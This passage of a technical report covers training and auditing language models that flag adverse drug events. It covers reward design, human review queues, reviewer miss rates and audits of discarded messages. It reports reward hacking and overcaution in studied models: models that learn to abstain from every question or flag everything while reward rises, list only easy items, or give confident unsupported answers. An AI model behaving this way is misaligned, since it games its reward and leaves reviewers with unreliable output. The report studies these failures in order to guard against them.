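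*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for question answering. When the model rarely answers, dividing by the spread makes any penalty act like a penalty of 1, which moves the threshold to 50%. Subtracting the average without dividing by the spread avoids the problem.

They also found that a model can learn to abstain from every question. They trained a small Qwen model on a mix of easy and hard questions, with a penalty for wrong answers high enough that answering everything would lose points. Within ten training steps, its median chance of answering a set of easy questions fell from 100% to less than 1%, although it still got 94% to 97% of them right when it had to answer. A larger model also stopped answering, and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. The usual safeguard, a term meant to keep the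 model close to its original behaviour, didn't help because its effect weakens as the model stops answering.

The invented inbox has a similar problem. Flagging all 10,000 messages gives a total penalty of 10,000, compared with 19,600 for accepting them all and 20,000 for dropping them all. A model that couldn't yet tell messages apart would do best by flagging everything, and it might get stuck doing that.

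### Rewarding accurate probabilities

The remedy that Che and colleagues recommend is to make the model always answer and state its confidence during training, and to apply the abstention threshold only in use. Damani and colleagues had already developed a reward of this kind. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and let q be the model's stated confidence:

reward = c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability of being right.

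Log loss also rewards accurate probabilities, but it is unsuitable here because it can score a deliberately wrong answer above one that might be right. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, whereas a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would score 0. Under the Brier version, the first answer would average 0.25 and the second would still score 0.

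The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions with some of the supporting paragraphs removed. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for a model trained only to be correct, and its calibration was far better. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.69, slightly below the 0.72 from the ordinary model's token probabilities, but it did better on six other datasets, at 0.68 compared with 0.60.

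For extraction, the model should give every candidate passage a probability that it describes a real event, and its loss should be the squared difference between that probability and the label. The company can then account for its costs when it sets the thresholds. It could instead multiply the loss on real events by w, but it would then have to correct the scores as it would with the weighted loss.

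The reward also has to cover passages that the model never lists. Otherwise the model could improve its score by listing only the easy ones. Scoring each unlisted event as if the model had given it a probability of zero prevents this.

Even then, errors near the discard threshold barely change the Brier score, so the team still has to calibrate the model's scores afterwards on labelled messages.

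### Results from abstention training

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain.

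Across checkpoints of one open model series, training the model to copy good answers and learn from human preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question, and later reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards reduced it. But on questions that lacked necessary context, abstention had already dropped sharply at the copying stage. Those questions are the most similar to a message that doesn't settle what happened.

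Results from 2026 are more encouraging, but mixed. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining could substantially reduce wrong answers without severely hurting accuracy, particularly in larger models. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reported inconclusive results from reinforcement learning, which varied between runs. One difficulty was that if every sampled output is an answer, changing the penalty for abstaining changes all the rewards equally, so the model learns nothing from it. A model that never flags would have the same problem, so it is sensible to start with labelled examples of good flags and add rewards later.

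*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trained one model on mathematics problems with five different rewards for abstaining. That approach might suit a company that loses more from missing some events than others, although changing the thresholds after training is simpler.

Very little of this evidence comes from extraction. The abstention results are mostly about trivia, mathematics and exam questions, and CheXpert's models take images as input. The extraction studies don't train models to flag ambiguous text. *EAGER* (Adjali, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used separate rewards for finding all the events and for not inventing extra ones, and outperformed earlier methods on average across seven datasets, including one on drug safety. But it rescales the rewards so that none dominates, which is wrong if an omission is fifty times as bad as a false alarm. *MedRepBench* (2025) trained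 a model to extract items from medical reports with a reward for recall alone and no penalty for extra items, and recall rose by 6%.

Two studies of medical scans suggest that the details of the reward matter. *Regulating Anatomy-Aware Rewards via Trajectory-Integral Feedback for Volumetric Computed Tomography Analysis* (2026) could shift its model towards precision or recall by changing the balance between two parts of the reward. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026), the apparent benefit of training depended on how the scoring handled findings that the report didn't mention. A drug safety team could see the same effect if its scoring doesn't distinguish "absent" from "not stated".

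### Tests for bad flagging habits

A model can earn a high reward and still be useless to reviewers, most obviously by flagging everything. The reward curve won't reveal this problem. In the collapse that Che and colleagues describe, the average reward rose while the model stopped answering. The team should keep several hundred plainly irrelevant messages, such as requests for a leaflet, and measure how many the model flags at each stage of training. Flagging 5% of such messages would mean up to 490 unnecessary reviews a month in the hypothetical inbox.

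**Hedging clear statements** does less harm to recall, but it makes the "possible" label meaningless. Pairs of messages that differ only in how certain they are can expose this error. The model should label "Mum had a fit last week and the hospital confirmed it" as present and "Mum may have had a fit last week" as possible. If it labels both as possible, it has learned to hedge even when the text is clear.

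Stock reasons for doubt, such as "information unclear, please review", don't help the reviewer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards a model for identifying the missing information as well as for abstaining, and its 3-billion-parameter model improved at both. *GRACE* (2026) scores the evidence that a model quotes alongside its answer, and a similar reward could require each flag to quote the doubtful words. To test for stock reasons, the team can shuffle the reasons from twenty flags and ask a reviewer to match them to the messages. The team can also delete "though the GP thought she fainted" from a message and check that "GP disagrees" disappears from the record.

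**Loss of calibration on new text** is the hardest to notice, because the model still does well on familiar messages. Damani and colleagues trained a model whose calibration error was 0.03 on the kind of question it had learned from and 0.21 on other datasets. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, confidence scores calibrated on one dataset ranked answers better on another, but the system still lost more points from wrong answers than it gained from right ones. The test is to leave one medicine, one language and one channel out of training, then compare the predicted and actual number of events in each, especially among messages that score below 1%.

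## Organising human review of flagged items

Reviewers get tired, trust the software too much and overlook rare events, but the cost calculations so far assumed that they always make the right decision about a flagged message. How the company organises their work therefore affects how many events it misses and which messages it should send them.

### The path of a flag

Suppose the message about Mum arrives on 1 June, and Drug A's product information doesn't list seizures.

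1. The system puts the message near the front of the queue, because the most serious reading of it is an unlisted seizure. Among messages of that kind, the one with the earliest deadline comes first. This one has until 16 June.
2. The reviewer sees the whole message, with the words about the fit and the faint highlighted. The highlighted sentence alone would leave out when Mum started Drug A.
3. The reviewer keeps the event, corrects it, rejects it with a reason, or records that the text doesn't settle the matter. No flag closes just because time has run out.
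4. A second reader checks some of the rejections without seeing the first reader's answer.
5. Someone writes to the sender. "What did you see happen?" is a better question than "Did she have a seizure?", which suggests an answer. The company doesn't wait for the reply before reporting, because the message already meets the four criteria.

The question to the sender needs a person responsible for it and a reminder date, because the event can still be lost if the email goes unanswered.

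### Workload and overflow

The 1,350 monthly flags average about 68 a day over 20 working days. At five minutes each, they take 5.6 hours a day to review. One person who can read carefully for six hours a day could just keep up, but would have almost no time to write to senders. If 100 flags a month lead to a question to the sender and each question takes ten minutes, the monthly total rises to 129 hours, nine more than the reviewer has available.

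The company should time its reviewers on flagged messages, which are harder than the rest. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) allowed 5 to 10 seconds for each difficult wildlife photograph that a model passed to a person, and 1 second for an easy one. If flagged messages took only twice as long as the company assumed, the queue would need 225 hours.

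A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. On 10,000 messages, that gap would mean 960 more reviews, or 80 hours at five minutes each.

Suppose a news story about Drug A doubles the flags to 135 a day. The reviewer reads 72 a day, so the backlog grows by 63 a day. If the reviewer takes messages in order of arrival, a message that arrives after about two and a half weeks will wait 15 days for its first reading, which is the entire deadline for an urgent report. Reading serious events first protects the urgent cases, but the others may wait indefinitely.

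Training more reviewers takes time, so the company needs a rule for flags that reviewers don't have time to read. Suppose they can read 1,000 of the 1,350 flags, and the other 350 contain real events at the typical rate of 6%, which makes 21 events. With the earlier costs of 100 for a miss, 2 for a false alarm and 1 for a review, dropping the 350 costs 2,100, accepting them unread costs 658, and reviewing them would have cost 350. The company should therefore keep the unread flags in the records, marked as unreviewed, until someone has time to read them.

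Reviewing a flag saves less when the message is more likely to be real. If a message has a 40% chance of being real, accepting it unread has an expected loss of 1.2, and a review saves only 0.2. At 10%, a review saves 0.8. The company should accept flags unread starting with the highest-scoring, except any that might be serious, and have reviewers read the rest.

When reviewers can't keep up with the queue, quietly raising the discard threshold until they can would be the worst response. It discards real events and invalidates any limit on the miss rate that the team calculated for the old threshold.

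### When reviewers miss events too

Let m be the share of real events that reviewers wrongly reject. For a message with probability p, a flag now costs R for the review plus m × p × M for the events that the reviewer loses. Discarding still costs p × M, and accepting still costs (1 − p) × A. Comparing the three gives new thresholds. The system should discard when

p < R / ((1 − m) × M)

and accept without review when

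p > (A − R) / (A + m × M)

With M at 100, A at 2 and R at 1, the thresholds are:

| Share of real events that reviewers miss | Discard below | Accept above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 50% |
| 5% | 1.05% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 1.11% | 8.3% |
| 30% | 1.43% | 3.1% |
| 49% | 1.96% | 1.96% |

The discard threshold barely moves, because a reviewer who catches nine in ten real events is still far better than discarding the items, which catches none. The acceptance threshold falls sharply, because using review to remove false alarms now carries a small chance of throwing out a real event each time, and losing an event is as bad as accepting fifty false alarms.

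The message asking whether it is safe to drive after a funny turn has a 10% chance of being real. The expected cost of accepting it is still 1.8, but the expected cost of reviewing it is now 2, with 1 for the reviewer's time and 1 for the one-in-a-hundred chance that the message is real and the reviewer rejects it. If reviewers miss 49% of events, review never has the lowest expected cost.

If reviewers miss 10% of the 81 real events in the whole queue, about 8 are lost and the monthly cost rises from 2,330 to 3,140. Review is still worthwhile, because accepting every flag unread costs 3,518. The two policies cost the same when reviewers miss about 15%, so a company that has never measured its reviewers' miss rate doesn't know whether review reduces its costs.

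Many safety teams would find a threshold of 8.3% hard to tolerate, since about eleven in twelve messages just above it are false alarms. A compromise is to let one reviewer correct a record but require a second to agree before anyone deletes it.

The company can't afford to do that for every flag, however. A first reader who goes through all 1,350 rejects about 1,277, including the 8 real events. Reading all the rejections again would recover about 7 events at 175 readings each, which is too many if a miss costs 100. But if the model gave a message a 30% chance, it still has about a 4% chance of being real after one reviewer has rejected it. With these costs, a second reading is worthwhile when the model's score was above about 10%. For a serious, unlisted event with a miss cost of 1,000, the cut-off is about 1%. (All this assumes that the two readers make independent mistakes, and both may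 well overlook the same vague wording.)

### Rare events are easy to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when they appear in 10% of images or fewer. The paper also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

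Only 6% of the flags in the invented example are real, so the queue falls within that range. Accepting every flag above 8.3% would make real events even rarer among the remaining flags, and reviewers might then miss a larger share of them.

Most of the research is on visual search, and reading a highlighted sentence is a different task. A closer comparison comes from Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, who analysed data from students judging blood cells as cancerous or not, one image at a time. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. Taking the majority vote of seven students made the miss rate higher. If each reader catches an event with probability q, a majority of three catches it with probability

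q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

which is less than q whenever q is below 0.5. So two reviewers shouldn't be able to outvote a third who sees an event. If a message stays whenever either of two independent readers would keep it, a 10% miss rate falls to 1%.

The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. Rich and colleagues found in 2008 that it persists even when a simple feature sets the target apart. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists other changes that failed to reduce it, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they haven't looked at. The evidence on whether having two people search helps is mixed.

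Their own remedy was to add "probes", extra images with a known target, and to give feedback after each one. They had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a target in 10% of 250 ordinary images. Adding 50 images with feedback, whether scattered or in one block, helped the students find more of the targets in the ordinary images, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Later experiments suggested that probes work by making targets seem more common, and that they mainly help with targets that resemble the probes. Airports already do something similar by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

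At the same ratio of one probe to five real items, the drug company would plant 270 messages a month and spend 22.5 more hours on review. The extra time is worthwhile if the probes lower the reviewers' miss rate by about 3.3 percentage points. The planted messages should include vague complaints like "not been right since" as well as obvious seizures, and the system has to remove them before they reach the safety database. They also let the company estimate m, which it needs for the thresholds.

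Another remedy is to ask reviewers for a probability instead of a yes or no. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled images were cancerous. Labels that combined nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. In another version, people gave probabilities. The researchers corrected each person's estimates, averaged nine of them and then corrected the average, using the formula

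ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

where p is the original probability, f is the corrected one, and α and β come from images with known answers. This missed only about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Without the final correction to the average, it missed about 55%.

Nine readings of every flag would take more than 1,000 hours a month, but the company can apply the same idea with one reader by asking for a probability instead of a yes or no. A reviewer who thinks a message is probably nothing has to reject it if those are the only choices. If the reviewer can answer "10%", the company can apply its own thresholds and keep the message. The company could use planted messages to check whether a reviewer's "10%" is accurate, but it can't learn much from them about estimates as low as 1%.

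Some misses may have simpler causes. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that letting them correct their answers reduces misses. An undo button would allow this and is easy to add. In a study of 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Shorter review sessions might help.

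### Trusting the model and tiring of its flags

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention caused by too many alerts, most of them false. Both can cause omissions in a review queue. If the record for Mum already contains "fainted", a reviewer who trusts the model may approve it without noticing the fit. The invented queue has about sixteen false flags for every real one, so a reviewer who has just rejected fifteen irrelevant flags may also reject the flag on this record out of habit.

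*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests wear down scrutiny until review becomes reflexive, which can happen long before any visible failure. The paper is a risk framework and gives no rate at which attention declines, so a company would have to measure that on its own staff. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that people who seldom need to intervene lose the ability to engage with the system, though they still have to be alert when it matters.

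*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a silent defect. They were often highly confident after missing one, and seeing the previous round's results didn't correct this. A visible failure seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects on the next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that planted messages should appear throughout the month, because the effect of an annual training day would probably wear off.

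People who detected a defect tended to spend longer on the task. The company could therefore look for reviewers who reject messages faster than anyone could read them, although reviewers who take longer aren't necessarily reading carefully.

Automation bias is a particular risk with omissions. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) predicts from earlier research that if an AI system leaves out a finding, the clinician won't catch it independently.

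### What to tell reviewers about the model's view

Two experiments tested what happens when people know that a model has passed a case to them, and they point in different directions.

Bondi and colleagues showed 198 people photographs from automatic wildlife cameras and asked whether each contained an animal. The researchers chose photographs the model had been unsure about, half of which it had classified correctly. People were right 58.4% of the time with no information about the model, and 61.9% when they knew only that it had deferred to a person. Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy overall, from 60.2% to 57.8%. The drop came from photographs the model had got wrong, where people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% otherwise. The researchers think knowing about the deferral made people concentrate harder, but they doubt the specific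 results will hold for other data or for experts.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, had 259 clinicians choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive lung disease, any combination of these, or none. The results below are for diagnoses that the model mostly got wrong:

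| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The model's predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the bad predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra misses. Misses rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who hadn't used such tools before and by 2 among those who had, though the study was too small to compare the groups formally. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain some of the increase.

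The experiments' results probably differ because each photograph involved a single question, while the clinicians saw predictions for some diseases and a deferral for others. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean the disease was absent, or given more weight to the diseases with predictions.

A half-completed extraction record has the same problem. If the screen shows "fainting: yes" and leaves the seizure field blank, the reviewer may read that as a "no". It seems safer to highlight the doubtful words, say that the text allows two readings, and ask about each reading separately with neither answer filled in. The reviewer can see the model's answer and score after answering.

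Neither experiment involved text extraction, so the company should test this on its own reviewers. It could show half of the planted messages each way and compare the misses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 31% versus 42%, it would need about 300 planted messages for each version, or a little over two months' worth.

### The CIOMS chapter on oversight

A chapter of the report that CIOMS published in December 2025 describes three arrangements for human oversight in drug safety. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision, a human on the loop helps design the system and monitors it, and a human in command decides whether and when to use it. Companies should do a risk assessment before running any drug safety process without a person in or on the loop, and how closely they monitor a system should depend on how much harm an undetected mistake could do.

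In the invented inbox, people are in the loop for the 1,350 flags but at most on the loop for the 8,500 discarded messages, so calling the whole system "human in the loop" would be misleading.

The chapter advises companies to encourage staff to challenge the model. It warns about automation bias and the opposite mistake of dismissing an unexpected output that turns out to be right. It also says a highly accurate system may need its own monitoring strategy, because people are more likely to miss very rare errors. Elsewhere, the report recommends testing the person and the model as a team, but acknowledges that drug safety has little experience of such tests.

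This is sensible advice, but the chapter gives no method for deciding how many items a person can review well. It also predicts that automation will make the drug safety workforce smaller and less experienced, which could weaken a plan that relies on experienced staff to catch the model's mistakes.

### Whether corrections reveal omissions

The CIOMS report gives the example of an extraction trial at an unnamed drug company. GPT-4 pulled information from source documents into a template, and software then matched its output to the fields of a case record. Four experienced professionals processed a set of cases, some entirely by hand and some starting from the completed fields. The model extracted an average of 69.4 data points per case. A person checked all of the output, and an average of 2.4 data points per case needed correction. The estimated efficiency gain was 39%, or about 20 minutes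 per case.

A correction rate of 3.5% sounds excellent, but it leaves out any omission that the reviewers didn't notice. Consider two invented systems:

| Per case | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values, all corrected | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Omissions that the reviewer adds | 0 | 1 |
| Omissions that nobody notices | 0 | 3 |
| Corrections in the log | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The log doesn't distinguish between them. CIOMS doesn't report how many of the 2.4 corrections were additions, and its risk description mentions false positives but has no separate entry for omissions.

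The screen may also have made omissions harder to notice. It highlighted the key terms that the model had extracted, which helps a reviewer check those values but draws attention away from the rest of the page. The time saving is harmless if reviewers only typed less, but if they also read less of the source, they had less chance of finding what was missing. With only four people, differences in their working speed could also explain part of the 39% time saving.

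The company could at least log changed, deleted and added values separately. In a share of cases, it could also have the reviewer list the events in the source before opening the model's record. If reviewers add far more events to the record in those cases than in the others, ordinary checking is missing omissions. (Checking a sample of what reviewers reject is part of the wider audit.)

### GSK's literature screening

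GSK's August 2026 account of its literature pilot is self-reported and includes no outside evaluation. Glaser and colleagues estimate that people would need 890 minutes to review the 89 articles, at about ten minutes each. The model processed them in 30 minutes, which they call a theoretical time reduction of about 97%.

That figure leaves out the time people spend checking the results. If someone still spent ten minutes on each of the 25 articles with an adverse event, checking would take 250 minutes and the saving in staff time would be about 72%. Adverse events also appeared in 28% of the pilot's articles, compared with 2% of those in a typical inbox, so accuracy in the pilot shows little about how many events the model or its reviewers would miss when events are rare.

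The model also wrote summaries for people to review later. All 89 summaries of abstracts were accurate, but 5 of the 89 summaries of full articles contained errors, which Glaser and colleagues trace to complex tables. Drug trials often report side effects in tables, so a reviewer who reads only the summary could miss one that the article clearly reported.

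## Auditing what the system missed

Nobody normally reads the 8,500 messages the system discards each month, so the company has to sample them to estimate how many real events they contain. It has to do this even if it set a limit on the miss rate before launch, because new events may not resemble the labelled ones.

Lawyers do the same after software sorts documents for a court case, and so do researchers after software screens abstracts for a systematic review. Lawyers use the term "elusion rate" for the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

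### Sampling the discard pile

Suppose an auditor reads 600 of the 8,500 discarded messages, chosen at random, and finds no real events. If a share p of the discarded messages were real events, the chance of finding none would be about (1 − p)^600. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.5%, so with 95% confidence the discarded messages contain at most 42 events. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same value of p. The system found 191 events, 81 flagged and 110 accepted, so its recall could be as low as 191/(191 + 42), or 82%.

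The auditor should always convert the elusion rate to recall, because elusion, like accuracy, looks good whenever events are rare. An elusion rate of 0.5% sounds much better than a recall of 82%, even though both can describe the same system.

Finding even one event changes the picture a good deal:

| Events found in 600 | Best estimate for the pile | 95% upper bound | Recall could be as low as |
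|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 42 | 82% |
| 1 | 14 | 67 | 74% |
| 2 | 28 | 89 | 68% |

To support a claim of 95% recall, the auditor has to show that the pile holds no more than 10 events. By the same formula, that requires reading a sample of about 2,550 messages and finding no events. That formula is for an infinitely large pile, though. Correcting for the pile's actual size lowers the number to about 2,000, because reading a large part of the pile leaves fewer messages where events could remain. At five minutes each, reading the sample would take 170 to 210 hours, compared with 112 for the whole review queue.

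Even a good system would usually fail this test. The hypothetical pile contains 9 events, so true recall is 95.5%, but a sample of 2,000 has only about a 9% chance of missing all nine. To prove 95% recall, a company needs a system whose true recall is considerably higher.

To confirm a higher target of 99% recall, the auditor would have to show that the pile holds at most one event, which would mean reading about 6,600 of the 8,500 messages. *Validation and Transparency in AI systems for pharmacovigilance* (Ohana, 2021) reports a literature-screening system that filtered out 55% of irrelevant articles on average at a target recall of 0.99. A team can tune a system to such a target on labelled articles, but could hardly confirm it by sampling what the system discards.

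Pooling several months of audits helps if the model and thresholds haven't changed. After five months, the auditor has read 3,000 discards and would expect to find about three events. If the auditor does find three, the best estimate of recall is about 96%, with a lower bound of about 90%.

All these figures depend on someone also reading the 150 accepted messages to learn that 110 of them are real. That reading takes another 12 or 13 hours a month.

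### Who reads the sample, and when

Only about one in 944 discarded messages contains an event. Events are even rarer for the auditor than for the reviewers, and people miss more of what they're looking for when it is rare. If the auditor catches only 70% of the events in the sample, finding none in a sample of 600 is consistent with up to 60 events missed by the system, instead of 42, and recall could be as low as 76%.

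Epping and colleagues warn that people who see the same low rate of real cases tend to make the same mistakes, so a second reader may help less than expected. Mixing the sampled discards, unmarked, into the ordinary queue with its planted messages would be better. About 4% of the real messages in the mixed queue would then describe an event.

The auditor should also read about 30 discards every working day instead of 600 at the end of the month. An urgent report found within a week can still meet its 15-day deadline.

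Reviewers' rejections need a separate sample. If reviewers miss 8 of the 81 real events in the queue, about 0.6% of their rejections are real events. That is six times the rate in the discard pile, so each message read is more likely to reveal a mistake. *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case from an earlier evaluation, in which national regulators' software detected some genuine duplicate reports but human assessors overwhelmed by false positives misclassified them.

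Suppose the auditor reads 200 rejections and 600 discards and finds no events in either sample. To be 95% confident in both bounds together, the auditor can allow each a 2.5% chance of error. The upper bounds are then 23 events among the rejections and 52 among the discards. Since 183 events survived review, the recall of the whole process could be as low as 71%, compared with the 82% figure, which accounts only for events the model missed.

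### Weighting the sample by score

A simple random sample spends most of the auditor's time on messages that the model considers almost certainly irrelevant. The auditor can instead read a larger share of the messages just below the discard threshold, and correct for this afterwards. Here is one way to divide 600 readings, with invented scores:

| Model's probability | Discarded messages | Events expected | Read in a random sample | Read in a weighted sample | Each event found counts as |
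|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 1% | 700 | 5 | 49 | 170 | 4 |
| 0.1% to 0.5% | 1,800 | 3 | 127 | 210 | 9 |
| Below 0.1% | 6,000 | 1 | 424 | 220 | 27 |

The last column is the number of messages in the band divided by the number read. An event found in the lowest band counts as 27 because the auditor read one in 27 of those messages. For rare events, the estimate is most precise when the auditor reads a share of each band proportional to the square root of its expected event rate. The table roughly follows this rule.

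The weighted sample should contain about 1.6 events a month instead of 0.6, and the typical error in the estimated total falls from about 11 events to 8. Finding more real omissions is probably the bigger benefit, because the team can study them.

However, the weighting relies on the model's scores, and the most worrying omissions are the ones it scored near zero, such as reports of a reaction that has no name yet. If reviewers find no events in 220 messages from the lowest band, that band could still contain as many as 81, compared with 42 if they find none in 424. It seems best to keep the random sample for estimating recall and add a smaller weighted one for finding mistakes.

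### Why test sets overstate performance

Random samples contain so few events that teams often build test sets with extra ones. CIOMS warns in its report that this enrichment can inflate both precision and recall.

Precision depends on how common events are in the test set. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* describes a prospective comparison in which a model had a sensitivity of about 95% and correctly cleared about 94% of the encounters without an event, but had a precision of about 15%. Those figures imply that about 1% of encounters involved an event. If half the encounters had involved one, the same model would have had a precision of 94%.

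If teams find the extra events by searching for words such as "seizure" or "rash", they will overestimate recall, because a model also finds those events easily. Suppose that 140 of the 200 monthly events are plainly worded and the model catches 98% of them, while the other 60 are vague and it catches 70%. Its true recall is about 90%, but a test set of only plainly worded events would give 98%.

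Noren, Meldau and Ellenius (2025), in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, name the same two pitfalls: an unrealistic balance of classes and a lack of difficult positive cases. They offer a checklist for companies that buy or build such models, and propose structured case-level examination, in which people study individual results alongside the statistics. Their case studies cover finding reports about pregnancy, detecting duplicate reports and removing people's names. Two papers from Noren's group at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs the World Health Organization's database of adverse event reports, show how duplicate detection and name removal work in practice.

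Duplicates are almost impossible to sample at random. In CIOMS's example of a database of a million reports, 10% of which have a duplicate, a randomly chosen pair has a one in ten million chance of being a match. Barrett and colleagues therefore measured recall on five sets of known duplicates from different sources, and for medicines it ranged from 40% to 86%. The model was the same each time, so a company with only one of those test sets would have got a recall estimate that depended heavily on which set it had. To measure precision, they labelled random samples of the pairs the model had flagged as duplicates, and 54% were genuine. That method gives a realistic estimate of precision, but it requires new labelling whenever the model changes, and it can't measure recall.

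Names are common enough in adverse event reports that a random test set can show how many a model misses. In *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, Meldau, Bista and colleagues (2024) used software to find training examples that were likely to contain names, but drew their 5,042 test narratives at random from reports to the UK's Yellow Card scheme. Only 71 contained a name. The model caught 87% of the words and initials that made up the names, with a precision of 55%.

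Recall depends on the unit counted. The model left at least part of a name in 13 of the 71 narratives, so its recall by narrative was 82%. With only 71 narratives, the true figure could plausibly be between about 71% and 89%.

An expert then reviewed every miss. One exposed a patient directly, two could have done so in combination with other details, and ten would not have identified anyone. The expert also checked the false alarms and found that the software had removed clinically relevant information from about one narrative in 160. A drug safety team could review its omissions the same way, checking whether each missed event was serious, whether the product information listed it and whether another report covered it.

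### Ambiguous labels

A random test set can still mislead if its labels are doubtful. Return to the 200 monthly events, and suppose that 40 of them are borderline, such as "not been right since". The model catches 152 of the 160 clear events and 28 of the 40 borderline ones, with 400 false alarms:

| Labelling rule | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline events count | 90% | 31% |
| Borderline events don't count | 95% | 26% |

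The second rule removes 12 omissions from the results and turns 28 correct flags into false alarms. A team that uses it will think the model misses little and flags too much, and may well raise the discard threshold.

CIOMS says the right rule depends on the use. An organisation may flag more suspected duplicates if a person reviews each pair than if software deletes them. CIOMS recommends written annotation guidelines, several assessors for at least part of the data, and annotators who don't know how the model works. Teams that reuse old records as labels should leave out any made under outdated rules. They also need to know which records an AI system helped to produce, since a new model could otherwise score well by repeating an old one's omissions.

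Reading individual errors shows how much the labels matter. In an example from the CIOMS chapter, a redaction model fails to remove "AF", which could be someone's initials or an abbreviation for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. If an expert can't tell which it means, we learn little about the model from the miss. Failing to remove a full name after "Mr" is much worse, even if overall recall is excellent.

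### The liver-injury audit

A model trained on text about Drug A may record information from its training instead of what is in the message. In *Confident but unsupported*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how closely models follow the evidence they are given. They asked five models to rate 47 drugs for risk of liver injury. Each model rated each drug three times with only the drug's name and three times with a packet of titles and abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical papers, for a total of 1,410 answers.

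For 38 of the drugs, the packet contained no direct evidence of liver injury. When given only the names of these drugs, the models abstained at rates from 5.3% (Qwen3.6-35B) to 33.3% (GPT-5.5). Every model also gave confident low-risk answers about some drugs that reference lists link to liver injury. When given the packet, all five models abstained for all 38 drugs, and only one of those confident low-risk answers remained.

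This shows that the models can follow a rule, but not that they can recognise missing evidence. The prompt stated how many direct records the packet contained and required the model to abstain or answer "uncertain" if there were none. In a smaller test with two of the models, packets with unlabelled evidence also raised abstention substantially, so the rule probably wasn't the whole explanation.

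The models differed more when the packet did contain evidence. Qwen chose a definite risk category only 25.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% to 100% for the others. Abstention counts alone would not have shown this difference, because none of the models abstained.

The most relevant result for drug safety came from a check on the packets themselves. Shi and colleagues repeated the PubMed searches, screened the results and reviewed 78 records that the packets might have missed. Eighteen contained direct evidence on five drugs whose packets had none. The packets had therefore captured direct evidence for 9 of the 14 drugs that had it, or 64%, and the true share may be lower because the check covered only titles and abstracts. The models had a perfect abstention record on those five drugs because an earlier step had lost the evidence. An audit of a message inbox can miss lost reports in the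 same way if it starts with the text that reached the model instead of the messages that reached the company.

Two experts also reviewed 24 of the low-risk answers given without a packet. One found three cases of inappropriate reassurance and the other found none, so disagreeing with a reference list is not always an error.

### Behavioural tests

Statistics from live messages can't show why a model misses an event, and some situations are too rare to sample. Behavioural tests use texts written for the purpose, where the team already knows the right answer.

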